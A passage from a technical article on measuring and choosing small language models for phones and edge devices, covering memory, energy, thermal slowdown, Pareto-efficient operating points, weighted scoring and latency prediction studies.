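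| Peak memory | The app may crash even if the model file fits |
| Energy per reply | It determines how many replies a battery can supply |
| Speed after repeated use | Phones slow down as they heat up |
| Share of usable replies | An app can't use an answer that it can't read |
| Accuracy with this same file, runtime and prompt | A 16-bit score from a server may not apply to a 4-bit copy on a phone |

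Tummalapalli and colleagues set a good example for most of these fields in their tests on two phones, a laptop and a Raspberry Pi. They list the operating system, runtime, file format and context limit for each device. They let each device rest for ten minutes in a room at about 22 °C and discarded a warm-up run before the 20 essays. Someone else could repeat this and see whether a phone slows down in the same way. But they didn't measure accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether the four compressed copies of the model were equally good.

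A comparison should record reply length, because it can vary between devices even when the model, prompt and greedy decoding are the same. In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, the essay was 564 tokens long on the Raspberry Pi, 646 on the Galaxy, 819 on the iPhone and 1,789 on the laptop. They attribute this to tokenizers and chat templates, but copies of one model should share a tokenizer. The four devices also used four different 4-bit conversions, which seem at least as likely a cause.

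The software probably cut off the laptop's essay, because the essay and its 258-token prompt total 2,047 tokens, one short of the 2,048-token context limit.

Differences in length also make energy per token a poor guide to battery life. At the same energy per token, the 1,789-token essay would use more than three times as much energy as the 564-token one. Energy per reply accounts for length, but it is hard to measure on a phone. An iPhone doesn't give apps a power reading, and Android's battery readings are rough. Leaving the field blank and stating the reason is better than guessing.

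Changing a device's power mode can affect speed as much as changing the model. The laptop ran on battery, which limited its graphics card to about 34 of the 75 watts it can draw. The phone in *EnerInfer* generated about 17 tokens per second at full speed and about 11 at the economical setting. If a table gives only the phone's name, readers can't tell which setting produced the reported speed.

### Choosing among four operating points

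An operating point is one model with a fixed prompt, precision, runtime and device, together with its measured accuracy and resource use. Suppose a developer wants a phone app to find appointments in messages and summarise long conversations. The app may use up to 4 GB of memory. A typical request has a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token reply. The request must finish within 10 seconds, even when the phone is warm.

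All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The two accuracy columns count unreadable replies as wrong.

| Operating point | Peak memory | Time when warm | Energy per request | Appointments | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4 billion parameters) | 4.2 GB | 13.3 s | 60 J | 84% | 88% |
| B (2 billion) | 2.1 GB | 6.2 s | 30 J | 70% | 82% |
| C (2 billion, another developer) | 2.4 GB | 7.5 s | 36 J | 66% | 82% |
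| D (1 billion) | 1.2 GB | 3.4 s | 16 J | 80% | 64% |

The developer begins with the limits. A is the most accurate and would win any ordinary benchmark table, but it is over both limits. A less careful record would have hidden this. Suppose that A's file is only 2.4 GB, and that on a cool phone it starts to reply after 5.6 seconds and writes 25 tokens per second:

- total time = time to first token + reply length ÷ decode speed
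- cool phone: 5.6 + 100 ÷ 25 = 9.6 seconds
- warm phone: 7.0 + 100 ÷ 16 = 13.3 seconds

Judged by its file size and its first run, A would have passed.

Next, the developer looks for the Pareto-efficient points, as Manik and Wang did for their models. C needs more memory, time and energy than B, finds fewer appointments and writes equally good summaries, so nobody with these requirements has a reason to choose C. B and D both remain candidates, because B writes better summaries while D is better on every other measure.

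The choice between B and D depends on how much each task matters. Let w be the weight of appointments, so that summaries have the weight 1 − w:

- score of B = 70w + 82(1 − w)
- score of D = 80w + 64(1 − w)

With equal weights, B beats D by 76 to 72. If four-fifths of the requests are about appointments, D beats B by 76.8 to 72.4. The two models tie when about 64% of requests are about appointments (w = 0.64). This tie point is more useful to know than either result, since developers can rarely predict exactly how people will use an app.

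At w = 0.6, B leads by 1.2 points. With 500 test questions per task, chance could easily produce a lead that large. The developer could reasonably pick D because it is faster and uses about half the energy.

A weighted average also assumes that a strength in one task makes up for a weakness in the other. If the app is useless unless both work, the developer can compare each model's weaker score instead, and B wins 70 to 64. Gilda and Gilda (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who combines scores should state which rule they used. On HELM Lite, which has results for 54 models on ten tests, none of the five best models by average is among the five best by weakest test.

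That example exaggerates the difference a little. One of the ten tests measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, and even good models score low on it, so ranking models by their lowest raw score is close to ranking them by translation. The two percentages in the phone example are easier to compare, if the developer judges summaries as strictly as appointments.

Before settling on D, the developer should look at B's unreadable replies. Suppose B gives a readable reply to 78% of the appointment requests and gets 90% of those right, for an overall score of 70%. Constrained decoding might raise that score well above D's 80%. It might also slow B down, so the developer has to measure B with constrained decoding as a new operating point.

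### Too many combinations

One objection to all this is the amount of work. Twenty models, three precisions, three runtimes and ten devices make 1,800 combinations, even with a single prompt. *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that it would take 42,000 processor-hours to find the best configuration for a single large model in a data centre, across two types of graphics processor and three kinds of workload.

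Most people don't need the whole grid. A developer with one phone can rule out many models by calculating their memory needs, use published scores to pick a few of the rest, and measure only those. A company that supports dozens of phones has a harder problem, and predicting speed from a few measurements could help.

Tu, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices*, trained a latency predictor on one Google phone and tested it on another. Its inputs describe the model, device, runtime and prompt, and include readings such as processor load and temperature. They then corrected the predictor with a few measurements from the second phone. The table gives the average error in the predicted total time per request.

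| Trained on | Tested on | Measurements for correction | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 8 Pro | Pixel 8 | 6 | 72.9% | 18.2% |
| Pixel 8 | Pixel 8 Pro | 20 | 390.7% | 32.4% |

Without the correction, the predictions were useless, even between two phones from the same product line. The second row is worse despite having more measurements, probably because the predictor had only 56 training examples from the Pixel 8, versus 204 from the Pixel 8 Pro. When Tu and colleagues trained and tested on the same phone, the average error was about 12% on the Pixel 8 and 6% on the Pixel 8 Pro. A simpler version without the load and temperature readings did about as well in these same-phone tests, which is encouraging because those readings aren't available until a model has been run.

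A prediction error of 32% is acceptable for deciding which models to measure, but not for making the final choice. In the invented example, A takes 13.3 seconds. A prediction 32% too low would be 9.0 seconds, so A would wrongly pass the 10-second limit, but the developer would discover the error when measuring it. Discarding a good model would be a worse mistake. B takes 6.2 seconds, and a prediction 32% too high would be 8.2 seconds, so B would still pass. But 32% is an average, and some predictions will be much further off.

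Tu and colleagues also tested the screening itself, with very few candidates. The predictor kept two of three models in one test and one of two in the other, and both times it kept the best model that met the time limit. Choosing the same number of models at random would have kept the best one in both tests one time in three.

Park and colleagues report a much smaller average error, 2.15%, for LENS, a method for data-centre AI accelerators. These accelerators need a separately compiled program for each length of text. To limit the number of programs, the software pads every text to the next standard length, such as 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Texts padded to the same length take about the same time, but one extra token can push a text up to the next standard length. In one test, going just past 4,096 tokens raised the time to first token from 71 to 171 milliseconds.

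LENS makes two timed runs for each standard length, which give it a prefill time and a time per generated token. It then adds these up:

- predicted time = prefill time for the prompt's padded length + the times for all reply tokens, each at the padded length of the text so far

The small error is plausible because LENS measures the same model and machine it makes predictions for, whereas the phone predictor has to apply what it learned to another device. LENS therefore can't predict the speed of a model that nobody has run on the chip. The test also doesn't show that LENS would work on a phone, where heat can slow the second run of the same prompt.

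Predicting speed shortens the list of candidates, but the developer still has to test the remaining models, including for accuracy, peak memory and usable replies.

### Cost, age and secrecy

Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the roughly 230,000 results in their collection would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mainly on the price of the models. They assume 1,000 questions per test and only 20 tokens per reply. At the lowest price they consider, generating those replies costs less than a cent per test, while the 18,000-token replies of a small reasoning model would cost about $7.

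The main difficulty with testing on a phone is the time it takes. Testing all four operating points in the invented example on 500 questions for each of the two tasks would take about eight and a half hours, so one phone could do it overnight. But generating 500 replies of 18,000 tokens at 25 tokens per second would take 100 hours. For tests that long, it makes sense to run the same model file on a faster computer and then check a sample of the answers on the phone. A developer who saves the replies can also re-mark them later without rerunning the test.

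Measurements also go out of date. Gilda and Gilda propose giving every score an expiry date, partly because test questions end up in the training data of later models. This affects comparisons with newer models more than the old score, since a model whose file hasn't changed since release has had no further training on the questions.

Speed measurements go out of date differently. An update to the runtime or the phone's operating system can suddenly change a model's speed, while an old phone with unchanged software may perform much the same for years, apart from the effects of its ageing battery. Repeating a few device measurements after each update would therefore be more useful than waiting for a fixed date. This works only if the record includes the software's version numbers. The record's format also needs a version number, because it may change too. Gilda and Gilda had to revise theirs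 13 times in five weeks.

Companies may have commercial reasons to keep details of their chips and software secret, which is a serious obstacle to simulating a chip. When Park and colleagues simulated an Amazon accelerator using estimates for the unpublished details, the time for matrix multiplication was off by 7.6%, but the times for some simpler operations were off by 232% to 323%. Secrecy is much less of an obstacle to measurement. LENS works without information about the chip's design, as does timing a model by hand on a phone.

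Models built into a phone or browser are harder to document than downloadable ones, for which a tester can name the exact file. The manufacturer may not disclose the built-in model's exact weights or their precision, and may replace them in an update. An outsider can still record the device, the software version and the date, and save the model's replies.
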